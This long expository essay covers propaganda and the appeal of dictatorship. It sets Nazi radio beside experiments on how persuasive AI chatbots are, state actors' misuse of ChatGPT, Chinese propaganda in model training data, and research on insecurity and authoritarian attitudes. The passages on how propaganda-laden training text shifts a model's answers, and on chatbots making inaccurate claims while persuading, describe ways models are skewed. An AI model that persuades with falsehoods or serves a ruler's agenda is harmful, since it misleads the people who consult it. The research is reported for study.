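These effects are modest compared with the Depression's, and the March election was hardly fair, since the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democrats' meetings. Radio held Hitler's party back until he took office, then helped him turn a share of power into a dictatorship.

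The effects of later broadcasts depended on a place's history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism was long-standing, Nazi radio led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after neighbours denounced them, and to more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. One measure of this history was whether a place's inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death, almost six centuries earlier. In places with little history of antisemitism, radio reduced both deportations and letters. Merely telling people that they could denounce Jews without being punished should not have made tolerant listeners less willing to do it. The broadcasts must therefore have changed some listeners' minds, and turned some of them against the message.

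### Experiments with AI conversation

Unlike a radio speaker, a chatbot can answer a doubtful listener. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* that December. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

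Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of its effect remained.

Personalisation hardly mattered in these experiments, although the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI will allow "hyper-personalized persuasion". Telling a model about the person's views and background added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The training that follows this stage could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

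Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and this model picked one. The method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching an older version of GPT-4o. A government or party therefore doesn't need the largest models to persuade people effectively.

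The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. But whatever led models to make more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate, probably because a model that produces 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive, since telling one model to invent information didn't increase its persuasiveness.

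Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied candidates instead of policies in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. Their experiments covered national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 Americans took part. Bailey and Torres (2025) explain in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Voters in Canada and Poland moved about ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

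*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It compared them with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people tested alongside AI in the first two experiments clearly beat it.

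| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | 13.9 points |

When the AI had to write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending each one, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from quantity, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the persuader had made things up.

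The 2025 estimates of the immediate effect have held up, and newer models may be somewhat stronger, although the two sets of experiments used different issues. Estimates of how long the effect lasts have changed more. In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A shift of 1.9 points after one conversation almost a year earlier is still remarkable, but the one-month figures had made the change look much more durable than it was.

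### From an experiment to a country

The hardest problem in AI persuasion is finding people willing to talk, and the researchers in all these experiments avoided it by recruiting volunteers. In the 2026 experiments, a typical conversation took 14 minutes. Participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be similar in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). People who know an AI is trying to persuade them might be more guarded than usual, or they might pay more attention than they would at home.

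If a party's chatbot shifts people by 13 points and one voter in twenty has a full conversation with it, average opinion moves by 0.65 points. If the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, about 0.1 points remain ten months later. An equally good chatbot from a rival party would cancel even that if it reached as many people. The calculation changes if people talk to the chatbot every week or the government bans the rival. German radio, for example, had its effect in 1933, when only one side controlled it.

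The experiments also measured opinions about single policies or candidates. A shift of twelve points on rail fares does not show that someone has become readier to accept a dictator, and beliefs about whether elections matter may be much harder to change. Nazi radio backfired among listeners who disliked its message, whereas 48% of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Perhaps AI did well with opponents because a chatbot can answer each person's objections. But few people feel as strongly about an ordinary policy as those radio listeners did about their Jewish neighbours, so the same may not happen with an extreme message.

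A would-be dictator, though, may only need to persuade people on single issues, much like the ones in the experiments, rather than persuade them that dictatorship is good. For example, a president who postpones an election only has to convince people that this postponement is justified, and later that a particular judge is corrupt.

### Russian and Iranian operations

Governments that try to influence people abroad have had trouble finding an audience. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two such campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The operation hired local people, who wrote much of what it published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators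 used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and only a little to generate propaganda. In the reports, they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. One of their successes relied on an old method, impersonation. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one event took place. A Polish news site reported it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

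The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and pitch them to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

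OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets generally reached more people than fake accounts did. Ben Nimmo, who investigates propaganda campaigns for the company, had earlier said in a story carried by LAist that AI does not solve the main problem, which is distribution. Other cases from 2026 fit this view, including an elaborate Russian website with its own index of national "sovereignty", which OpenAI said seemed to have reached fairly small audiences.

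These are only the campaigns that OpenAI caught. More careful ones may still be running, perhaps on models that nobody monitors. The campaigns it caught are also weak evidence about what a government could do at home. Iran's operators had to persuade foreign editors to publish them, an obstacle that Iran's government doesn't face on its own state television.

### Control over the assistants people consult

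AI assistants largely avoid the problem of reaching an audience because people come to them. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of their questions are about politics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to the models, developers could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Even if competing campaigns cancelled each other out, a bias in the assistant that voters on both sides use would remain.

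An assistant can also influence people without arguing for a position. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions in a later survey leaned the same way. The study covered a single session on a mild subject, but people may use an assistant for years.

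Governments can influence what assistants tell people by giving orders to the companies that make them or by influencing the text from which models learn. China has required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" since August 2023. *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, found a great deal of Chinese state propaganda in open collections of Chinese-language training text. Commercial models had memorised distinctive phrases from it. When the researchers gave an open model extra training on state media, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

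The extra training is the strongest evidence, since it shows that propaganda itself can change a model's answers. The gap between languages could have other causes, such as differences in what Chinese and English speakers write about politics. But if Waight and her colleagues are right, a government that controls its press can affect foreign companies' models without contacting them. Censorship would strengthen the effect by removing text that contradicts the propaganda.

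A ruler who controlled his country's main AI assistant could have it defend his policies, change the subject when someone asks about an arrest, or mention that the police keep records of such questions. It could also refuse to translate a leaflet or say where a march begins. These refusals might matter most, because they don't depend on persuasion and so would affect even people who already hate him. They would also require fewer staff than deleting posts, since there would be no translated leaflet to delete.

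It is harder to spread propaganda through a chatbot where people have a choice of chatbots. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. People could compare Grok with rival assistants, and journalists were free to write about it. A subtler change would have been harder to spot, especially one that made the assistant leave something out. Open-weight models offer some protection, but only to people who know they need another source and can get one.

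### AI as a check on politicians

AI can also make people harder to deceive. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) argues that AI could let ordinary citizens check a politician's statement against the evidence and the politician's past statements, which used to take time and expertise. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false, but only by about as much as those who used an ordinary internet search. The benefit is therefore small for people who would have searched anyway, but it could be larger for those who find searching tedious or can't judge the results.

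Software can also look for wrongdoing that no citizen would think to ask about. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program, Rosie, goes through members of parliament's expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. Rosie lets citizens monitor politicians with the kind of automated search that secret police would like to use on the public, but it depends on parliament releasing the records.

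AI persuasion can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. But chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the effect depends on what the people in charge of the model want it to do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Because listeners could rarely tell the difference, the researchers think accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy AI.

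Page's hopeful scenario explicitly depends on a similar condition, namely that assistants serve their users and companies have little central influence over what the assistants tell people. Democracies with several competing assistants may come fairly close to this, but a dictatorship is unlikely to allow it.

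## Why insecurity might make people want a strong leader

Nazi radio had the most effect on listeners who already leaned towards its message. Insecurity may be one source of that leaning, if it makes people more willing to accept a dictator. Since 1941, researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for why insecurity might have this effect. The explanations differ on who should react to insecurity, how quickly, and which kind of insecurity matters, so evidence for one can count against another.

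### From fear of freedom to shame

The German émigré psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that freedom itself could be frightening. The end of medieval society, he wrote, had released people from fixed roles but left many feeling isolated and powerless, and some escape this feeling by submitting to a leader. He thought Hitler's keenest supporters were shopkeepers, artisans and clerks, whose savings had vanished in the inflation of 1923 and whose social standing had fallen with the monarchy. In his view, they wanted the submission itself, so meeting their material needs would not have ended their support.

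In *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), the American psychologist Abraham Maslow ranked needs by urgency, with food and safety ahead of love, esteem and self-fulfilment. He argued that an urgent need crowds out the rest, so a starving man treats freedom as a luxury. On this view, the man would tolerate a dictator who fed him, even with no special liking for dictators, and should care about freedom again once he could count on his next meal. Maslow later added that threats to law and order commonly make people readier to accept dictatorship or military rule. He also thought that people whose needs had been satisfied early in life could bear later hardship better.

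The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued in 1959 that workers in many countries favoured unions and welfare spending but were less tolerant of dissenters than richer people were. He blamed this intolerance on poor schooling, harsh upbringing, isolation from political organisations and insecure incomes. He nevertheless regarded classic fascism as a middle-class movement. Among his critics, Lewis Lipsitz (1965) found that much of the difference in authoritarian attitudes disappeared when he compared workers with middle-class people who had a similar education. If Lipsitz was right, insecure incomes mattered less than Lipset thought.

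In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that insecurity changes a society's values slowly, because people form their basic values before adulthood. Those who grow up safe and well fed take survival for granted and come to value freedom and self-expression, while those who grow up poor or in wartime care more about order. A recession should therefore change adults' values only a little, and most change should come as one generation replaces another. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Inglehart added a faster process, in which older and less educated people react against a society that has become more liberal than they are, and economic hardship strengthens the reaction.

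Karen Stenner's *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005) divides people by disposition. Some have a lasting preference for sameness and obedience, but it has little effect on their politics while leaders seem to deserve respect and most people seem to share the same values. When that consensus breaks down, which Hadarics (2025) calls a normative threat in *Social Equality Is Rather Threatening Than Normative to Authoritarians*, these people become more intolerant. Everyone else should react much less. Losing a job is not in itself a normative threat, because it does not threaten shared values.

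Aaron Kay and colleagues (2008) think almost anyone who feels unable to control their own life might rely more on an outside power, such as God or the state. According to their theory of compensatory control, people need to believe that the world is orderly, and relying on such a power can restore that belief. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* (Torres-Vega, Ruiz and Moya, 2021) cites evidence that a weaker sense of control increases support for the incumbent government. That government may be democratic, so the theory predicts support for a strong state, but only sometimes for a dictator.

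In the newest theory, Neerdaels, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2024) argue that poor people often feel ashamed because they are shut out of ordinary social activities, such as going to a restaurant or a concert. Authoritarian leaders emphasise unity and conformity, which seems to promise these people a way back into society. Submitting to authority may also relieve them of some responsibility for their situation.

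| Theory | Who should react | How fast | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fromm | People who have lost their ties and social standing | Over years, faster in a crisis | Isolation and powerlessness |
| Maslow | Anyone short of food or safety | As soon as the need is urgent, with a reversal once it passes | Hunger or danger |
| Lipset | Workers with little education | Over a lifetime | Upbringing, isolation and insecure income |
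| Inglehart | Generations that grew up insecure | Over decades | Poverty or war in childhood |
| Stenner | Only people with the disposition | Quickly | Conflict over values and loss of respect for leaders |
| Kay | Almost anyone | Within minutes | A loss of personal control |
| Neerdaels | Poor people who feel ashamed | Within minutes, for as long as the shame lasts | Exclusion and loss of worth |

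Suppose the accounts clerk loses her job to software, but unemployment benefit covers her rent and food. Maslow's theory predicts little change in her politics, since she can still meet her basic needs. Kay's theory predicts that she will quickly want a stronger state. On the shame theory, her reaction may depend on whether she alone lost her job or her whole department did, because people who share a misfortune have less reason to feel ashamed of it. If Inglehart is right, the job loss will affect her young daughter's eventual politics more than her own.

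### What the questionnaires measure

Most research on these theories measures authoritarian attitudes, which differ from support for dictatorship. The best-known questionnaire, Bob Altemeyer's Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale, combines submission to authority, aggression that authorities approve of, and attachment to tradition. Torres-Vega and colleagues point out that many of its questions describe typical right-wing opinions, so the scale cannot distinguish authoritarian people from conservative ones.

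The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, takes a less political approach by asking which qualities are more desirable in a child. *Personality traits are directly associated with anti-black prejudice in the United States* lists the four choices: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, and being considerate or well behaved. A strict grandmother might choose obedience and good manners every time and still be horrified if a president cancelled an election. The answers therefore don't show that anyone wants a dictator, though they may reveal a disposition that a dictator could exploit, as Stenner believes.

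The World Values Survey uses more direct questions. Respondents in countries on every inhabited continent rate several ways of governing, including rule by a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections, and rule by the army. Support for a third option, in which experts make the decisions, is harder to interpret, because someone who wants economists to set taxes may not want military rule.

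### Hard times and calm times

The psychologist Stephen Sales looked for signs of authoritarianism in public records instead of questionnaires. In 1972 he compared American churches between the two world wars and found that strict, authoritarian denominations gained converts faster in bad economic years, while less authoritarian ones did better in good years. In 1973 he compared the 1920s with the 1930s and found, among other signs, that comic-strip heroes had become more powerful and interest in astrology had grown. He then made the same comparison between the calmer early 1960s and the turbulent years after 1967. Richard Doty, Bill Peterson and David Winter (1991) used similar indicators and found that most of them fell as the United States became less threatened during the 1980s.

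These studies are ingenious because they measured behaviour, such as buying comics, in people who didn't know they were being studied. But the 1930s differed from the 1920s in many ways besides unemployment. National totals also can't show whether the people who felt threatened were the ones who changed. A man who lost his job might have stopped going to church while his anxious but employed neighbour joined the Adventists. And joining a strict church differs from accepting a dictatorship because church membership is voluntary.

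Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, tested whether individuals moved to the right in response to threats. They took the answers that 11,189 Dutch people gave in up to 14 survey rounds between 2007 and 2023, and matched each round with national figures for unemployment, homicide and immigration and with the peak of the Covid pandemic. The Dutch surveys provided 11 measures, from self-described ideology to views on working mothers. They also analysed surveys of 9,040 Americans. They found minimal support for a conservative shift in either country, and two personality traits, openness and conscientiousness, did little to predict who would shift.

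This result is a reason not to assume that bad news automatically makes a country more conservative. It is limited evidence about dictatorship, because moving to the right is different from becoming authoritarian, and neither is the disposition Stenner describes. The Dutch panel includes thousands of people but captures national conditions in only 14 survey rounds, and a national unemployment rate doesn't show which of those people lost their jobs.

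Lipset's and Inglehart's theories need to be tested over long periods. Norris and Inglehart wrote in 2019 that Lipset's thesis "stands the test of time". Brunkert, Puranen and colleagues (2025), in *The democracy falling narrative*, are more sceptical. They compared surveys from European Union countries 20 to 25 years apart, dividing voters into five classes by income, education and occupation. They argue that even if insecure voters hold more authoritarian views, this can explain the growth of right-wing populist parties only if those views have become more common or more extreme. They found no polarising shift in opinion that accounted for the parties' rise.

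One suggestion is that right-wing populist parties may have mobilised people who had stopped voting because nobody represented them, and that social media probably helped. This would fit Stenner's theory better than Lipset's, because the voters' attitudes would have been there all along. However, this idea was proposed for further research. Right-wing populist parties also compete in free elections, so even a voter who knows what such a party wants has not necessarily chosen authoritarian rule.

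### Experiments on shame and social breakdown

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers decide at random who faces the threat. Neerdaels's team recruited 401 people through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half read about the daily lives of poor Americans and half about wealthy ones, and then each person wrote a few sentences on how they resembled that group. Those who read about poverty felt more ashamed, and people who felt more ashamed expressed more support for authoritarianism. Stress and anxiety did not explain the link.

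The team had randomly assigned which text people read, but not how ashamed they felt, so they ran a second experiment with 259 people to test shame directly. Half described a time they had felt ashamed and half described the previous day. Those who recalled feeling ashamed supported authoritarianism more. However, any bad memory might have had the same effect, because the other group was not asked to recall something equally unpleasant, such as a frightening experience.

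Data from the Dutch panel, which includes people who are actually poor, also fitted the theory. But *Shame makes people living in poverty more supportive of authoritarianism, study finds* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that the associations were small, so poverty is far from the main explanation for these attitudes. The experiments mostly show how people respond to a few minutes of imagined poverty or remembered shame. Someone who has been poor for ten years may have grown used to the shame, or become angry about it and joined a union.

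The same three researchers and Ali Teymoori tested another explanation in *When lack of control leads to uncertainty* (Neerdaels et al., 2024). It starts with anomie, sociologists' term for the perception that a society's norms and leadership are breaking down. The paper proposes that this perception makes people feel powerless over politics, that repeated powerlessness makes politics seem confusing, and that a strong leader then appeals to them because he promises order and clarity. Answers from 1,504 Germans in a 2006 survey fitted this explanation, although the indirect link from anomie to authoritarianism was small.

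The team then ran an experiment on each step, with 846 Americans in total. Dolan (2025), in *Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows*, describes them:

- Some participants read about a future United States with decaying morals and ineffective leaders, while others read about a cohesive, well-run country or about architecture. The bleak future made people feel more powerless and increased their support for authoritarianism.
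- Participants who imagined having no influence over the government found politics more uncertain than those who imagined having some.
- Participants who read a text that made politics seem uncertain were more likely to support a strong leader who might bypass democratic principles.

The last result comes closer to showing a preference for authoritarian rule than most in this field. But reading about a country with ineffective leaders practically prompts people to ask for a better one, and participants did not have to live with their choice. The bleak story also combined social breakdown with a lack of leadership, and the two may have different effects. PsyPost's *Study provides first evidence of a causal link between perceived moral division* describes surveys in which people who thought the social fabric was tearing leaned towards figures such as Donald Trump or the Australian nationalist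 Pauline Hanson. A perceived lack of leadership could instead favour progressives such as Bernie Sanders.

If this causal chain is right, relieving poverty would be only part of the remedy. In Troester's *How Voter Support for Authoritarianism Is Linked to Political Anomie*, one of the researchers recommends that democratic leaders explain their decisions clearly and admit what they don't know. Economic conditions may still matter indirectly. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Wealth Inequality Linked With Greater Support for Populist Leaders* describes work by the psychologist Jolanda Jetten and her colleagues, who studied whether inequality makes society seem to be breaking down and so makes people want a strong leader. They think rising inequality may explain part of the growth in support for populists who are willing to abandon democratic principles.

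### Threat in 59 countries

*Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), by the psychologist Lucian Conway, is the largest survey study of individuals, with 84,677 people. Conway combined more than 20 World Values Survey questions into a single index of threat. The questions were about going without food or medicine, crime in the neighbourhood, voter intimidation, and worries about war or unemployment. He measured support for autocracy with the questions about strong leaders, armies and experts. In every region, people who reported more threat supported autocracy more, even after he allowed for age, sex, education, income and ideology.

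The link was stronger among right-wing people and in rich Western democracies. This fits poorly with Maslow's theory, which suggests the link should be strongest where many people go hungry. But dictatorships are more common among poor countries, and in a dictatorship insecure people may blame the dictator, while some respondents may be too frightened to answer honestly. Conway's index also combines hunger with other dangers, so its overall result cannot show how much hunger alone matters.

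Another weakness of the threat index is that people who already favour strong leaders may report more threat. A man's authoritarian outlook might make him see his street as dangerous, rather than the danger making him want the army in charge. Conway's data cannot rule this out because they come from a single round of surveys, as Dolan (2025) notes in *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected*. There is some reason to suspect it, because Dolan (2025) reports in *Right-wing authoritarianism linked to perceived threat from minoritized groups* that people with strongly authoritarian attitudes tend to see minorities as more threatening. Questions about facts, such as whether a family has gone without food, are less vulnerable to this problem than questions about worry.

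Torres-Vega and colleagues ran two surveys in Spain, of 185 and 413 people, asking how threatened people felt by the country's economic crisis and whether they saw the world as a dangerous place. They then described a political leader who made decisions alone and ignored suggestions, without saying whether the leader was on the left or the right, and asked whether people would trust this person. The researchers conclude that economic threat promotes trust in authoritarian leaders by leading people to see the world as dangerous and to adopt authoritarian attitudes.

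The effect they measured is much smaller than that conclusion suggests. In the first survey, each extra point of crisis threat on a five-point scale was associated with 0.23 points more belief in a dangerous world. Each point of that belief was associated with 0.09 points more authoritarianism, and each point of authoritarianism with 0.68 points more trust in the leader. Multiplying these gives 0.014 points of trust on a seven-point scale. Someone who felt as threatened as possible would therefore trust the leader only about 0.06 points more, through this route, than someone who felt no threat at all. Other routes linked threat to less trust, and overall, crisis threat had no detectable effect on trust in either survey. Average trust in the leader among these respondents in Spain was low, at below 2 out of 7.

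Low income and education were somewhat better predictors. Poorer and less educated people trusted the leader more in the first survey, but this relationship almost disappeared in the second. People who felt that citizens had little influence over politics were both more authoritarian and more trusting of the leader, which fits the theories about control. Both surveys questioned people only once, so it is again uncertain what caused what.

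### One's own finances and the country's

The theories of Maslow and Neerdaels are mainly about people's own hardship, whereas Stenner's is about the condition of society. Answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies fit Stenner's theory better. People who felt insecure about their own finances were not significantly more authoritarian than others, but people who expected the national economy to do badly were. They also trusted the government less and felt more negatively about groups such as Muslims and immigrants. The pattern held after controlling for party loyalty.

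Few Americans in that survey were starving, so its results are only weak evidence against Maslow. But they count against the idea that office workers turn to a strongman because they fear for their own salaries. Pessimism about the national economy is also partly a political opinion. People who disliked President Obama, perhaps for cultural reasons, had a motive to think the economy was failing under him.

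How threat relates to people's politics also depends on the kind of threat. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, compared six types of threat among 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. Economic threats tended to go with left-wing views on the economy, while threats of violence tended to go with right-wing views on culture. There were exceptions, and the associations varied between countries in ways that 26 national characteristics mostly could not explain. In a particularly clear contrast, PsyPost's *Feelings of deprivation push Germans to the right* reports that the same feelings pushed Americans to the left.

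A person who fears unemployment may want better unemployment insurance, which an elected government can provide. This supports Roosevelt's version of the argument, in which hunger endangers democracy when the government is too weak to relieve it. But a would-be dictator could promise the same insurance. Arikan and Sekercioglu (2019) found that people with an authoritarian disposition tend to support redistribution, and more so under economic threat, so such a leader might gain by offering them both welfare and order.

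### Status or hardship

The best-known dispute about personal hardship concerns Donald Trump's election in 2016, which many journalists explained by the anger of workers who had lost out economically. Mutz (2018) tested this explanation in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, using a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in October 2012 and October 2016. People whose income had fallen, or who had lost a job, were no more likely than others to move towards Trump. People who had become keener on their own group's dominance were more likely to do so, as were those who now felt further from the Democratic candidate on trade, immigration and China.

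Mutz concluded that members of high-status groups, such as white people, Christians and men, feared losing their position at home and America's position in the world. Comparing people with their earlier selves strengthens her evidence, because it removes the effect of any personal trait that stays the same. But few people start looking for work between any two elections, so her estimate of how job-seeking affects their vote is very imprecise. It is compatible with anything from cutting someone's odds of voting Republican by nine-tenths to tripling them.

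Morgan (2018), in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, reanalysed Mutz's data and objected mainly to how she had sorted the questions. Mutz counted opposition to free trade and fear of China as signs of status threat, partly because prejudice predicts views on trade better than the vulnerability of a person's own job does. Morgan counted them as economic, because the China question mentioned jobs and Trump had told workers that they were losing their jobs because of trade deals. This choice matters because, by Mutz's estimates, the candidates' changed positions on trade raised the probability of voting for Trump by almost five percentage points, compared with about one point for the growing desire for group dominance.

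Morgan also used a separate survey from 2016 to examine why white voters without a degree favoured Trump so heavily. Trump's share of the vote was 24.2 percentage points higher among them than among white graduates of similar age, sex, income and religiosity. Adjusting for economic interests, as Morgan defined them, reduced the gap to 7.3 points, and adding views on immigration and foreign policy reduced it to 1.0. Adjusting for status threat alone reduced it to 0.6. Since either set of attitudes could account for almost the whole gap, Morgan called the contest between the two explanations "probably a tie". *The Economic and Social Roots of Populist Rebellion* (Ferguson, Page and colleagues, 2018) also found that economic issues mattered alongside racial resentment and sexism.

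Morgan's objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that personal hardship explains support for Trump. His analysis counts the belief that trade is ruining American workers as economic, even when the person who holds it has a safe job and a good income. His findings are therefore consistent with the idea that people react more to what they think is happening to their country than to their own finances. Neither side shows that Trump's voters wanted a dictator, because a vote in a real election combines too many motives. For this reason, some researchers ask people to choose between invented candidates who differ in their respect for democracy.

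## Economic crises and the fall of democracies and dictatorships

Surveys cannot show whether insecurity brings dictators to power, so researchers have to look at past crises. They have studied Germany's crisis of the early 1930s more closely than any other. According to *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021), the number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. Over the same years, the Nazis grew from a fringe party into the largest in parliament.

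| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Communist share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 14.3% |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| March 1933 (not a free election) | 43.9% | 12.3% |

### Who turned to the Nazis

Unemployment and the Nazi vote rose together, but this doesn't show that the unemployed voted for Hitler. The ballot was secret, and there were no reliable opinion polls. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimates how people in different occupations voted by combining election results from 681 precincts with census figures on jobs.

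Suppose a precinct has 1,000 voters, 600 of them self-employed, and the Nazis win 700 votes. The other 400 voters can account for at most 400 of those votes, so at least 300 came from self-employed voters. Limits like these are often too wide to be useful on their own, so King and colleagues combined them with a statistical model that compares precincts with different mixes of occupations.

One study found that unemployed Germans were less likely than others to vote for the Nazis. Those who turned against the government mostly chose the Communists, or sometimes the Social Democrats in Protestant areas. The Nazis did best among people who had lost much of their income but were unlikely to lose their work, such as shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, the relatives who helped them, and domestic workers. The study calls these people the working poor, although the census category for the self-employed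 also included lawyers and a few industrialists.

In July 1932, 31% of all eligible voters chose the Nazis, but the model's estimate for self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment is above 90%. That is hard to believe, and King and colleagues warn that they had to estimate 30 numbers from 11 known ones, so the direction of the difference is easier to trust than its size. Fromm seems to have been right that shopkeepers were among Hitler's strongest supporters. He thought the same of clerks, but office workers in Protestant areas were no more likely to vote for the Nazis than the country as a whole, which counts against that view.

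Voters' economic interests can explain much of this pattern. The Communists offered the unemployed welfare and common ownership, which had little appeal for shopkeepers. The Nazis promised to protect private property, make credit cheap and give farmers a place of honour in the nation. Farm workers in Catholic areas had more reason to stay with the Centre Party because it had ties to the Church and to local welfare programmes. The Nazis also wanted farms to pass undivided to one heir, which did not suit families in the south and west who could live off small plots.

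King and colleagues conclude that Germans voted much as people in any democracy tend to during a slump, by punishing the parties in power. This explains why governing parties lost support, and perhaps which opposition party each group preferred. But Hitler openly despised parliament, so a shopkeeper who voted for him to get cheap credit still knowingly voted for authoritarian rule. It may have mattered that German democracy was only 14 years old and that the shopkeeper had already lived through hyperinflation under it.

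Few voters switched between the Communists and the Nazis. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, the Nazis won over about half of the voters in Protestant areas who had previously stayed at home or backed small parties, but only 1% or 2% of the Communists there. Two groups that had both suffered badly in the Depression therefore moved in opposite political directions, and most of them stayed with the party they had chosen.

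### Spending cuts and a failed bank

Government policy made the Depression harder on some places than on others. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree, and Germans called him the "Hunger Chancellor". Real spending by the national government fell 14% between 1930 and 1932, and spending by the states fell 8%.

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared about 100 cities and 1,000 districts over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Each one-standard-deviation increase in austerity was associated with a Nazi vote between a quarter and half of a standard deviation higher. Cuts to health and welfare were most strongly linked to the Nazi vote. Death rates also rose more in cities with larger health cuts, and accounting for these deaths weakened the link between the cuts and the Nazi vote by about a third. This suggests that some of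 the effect came from physical suffering, although the estimates are imprecise.

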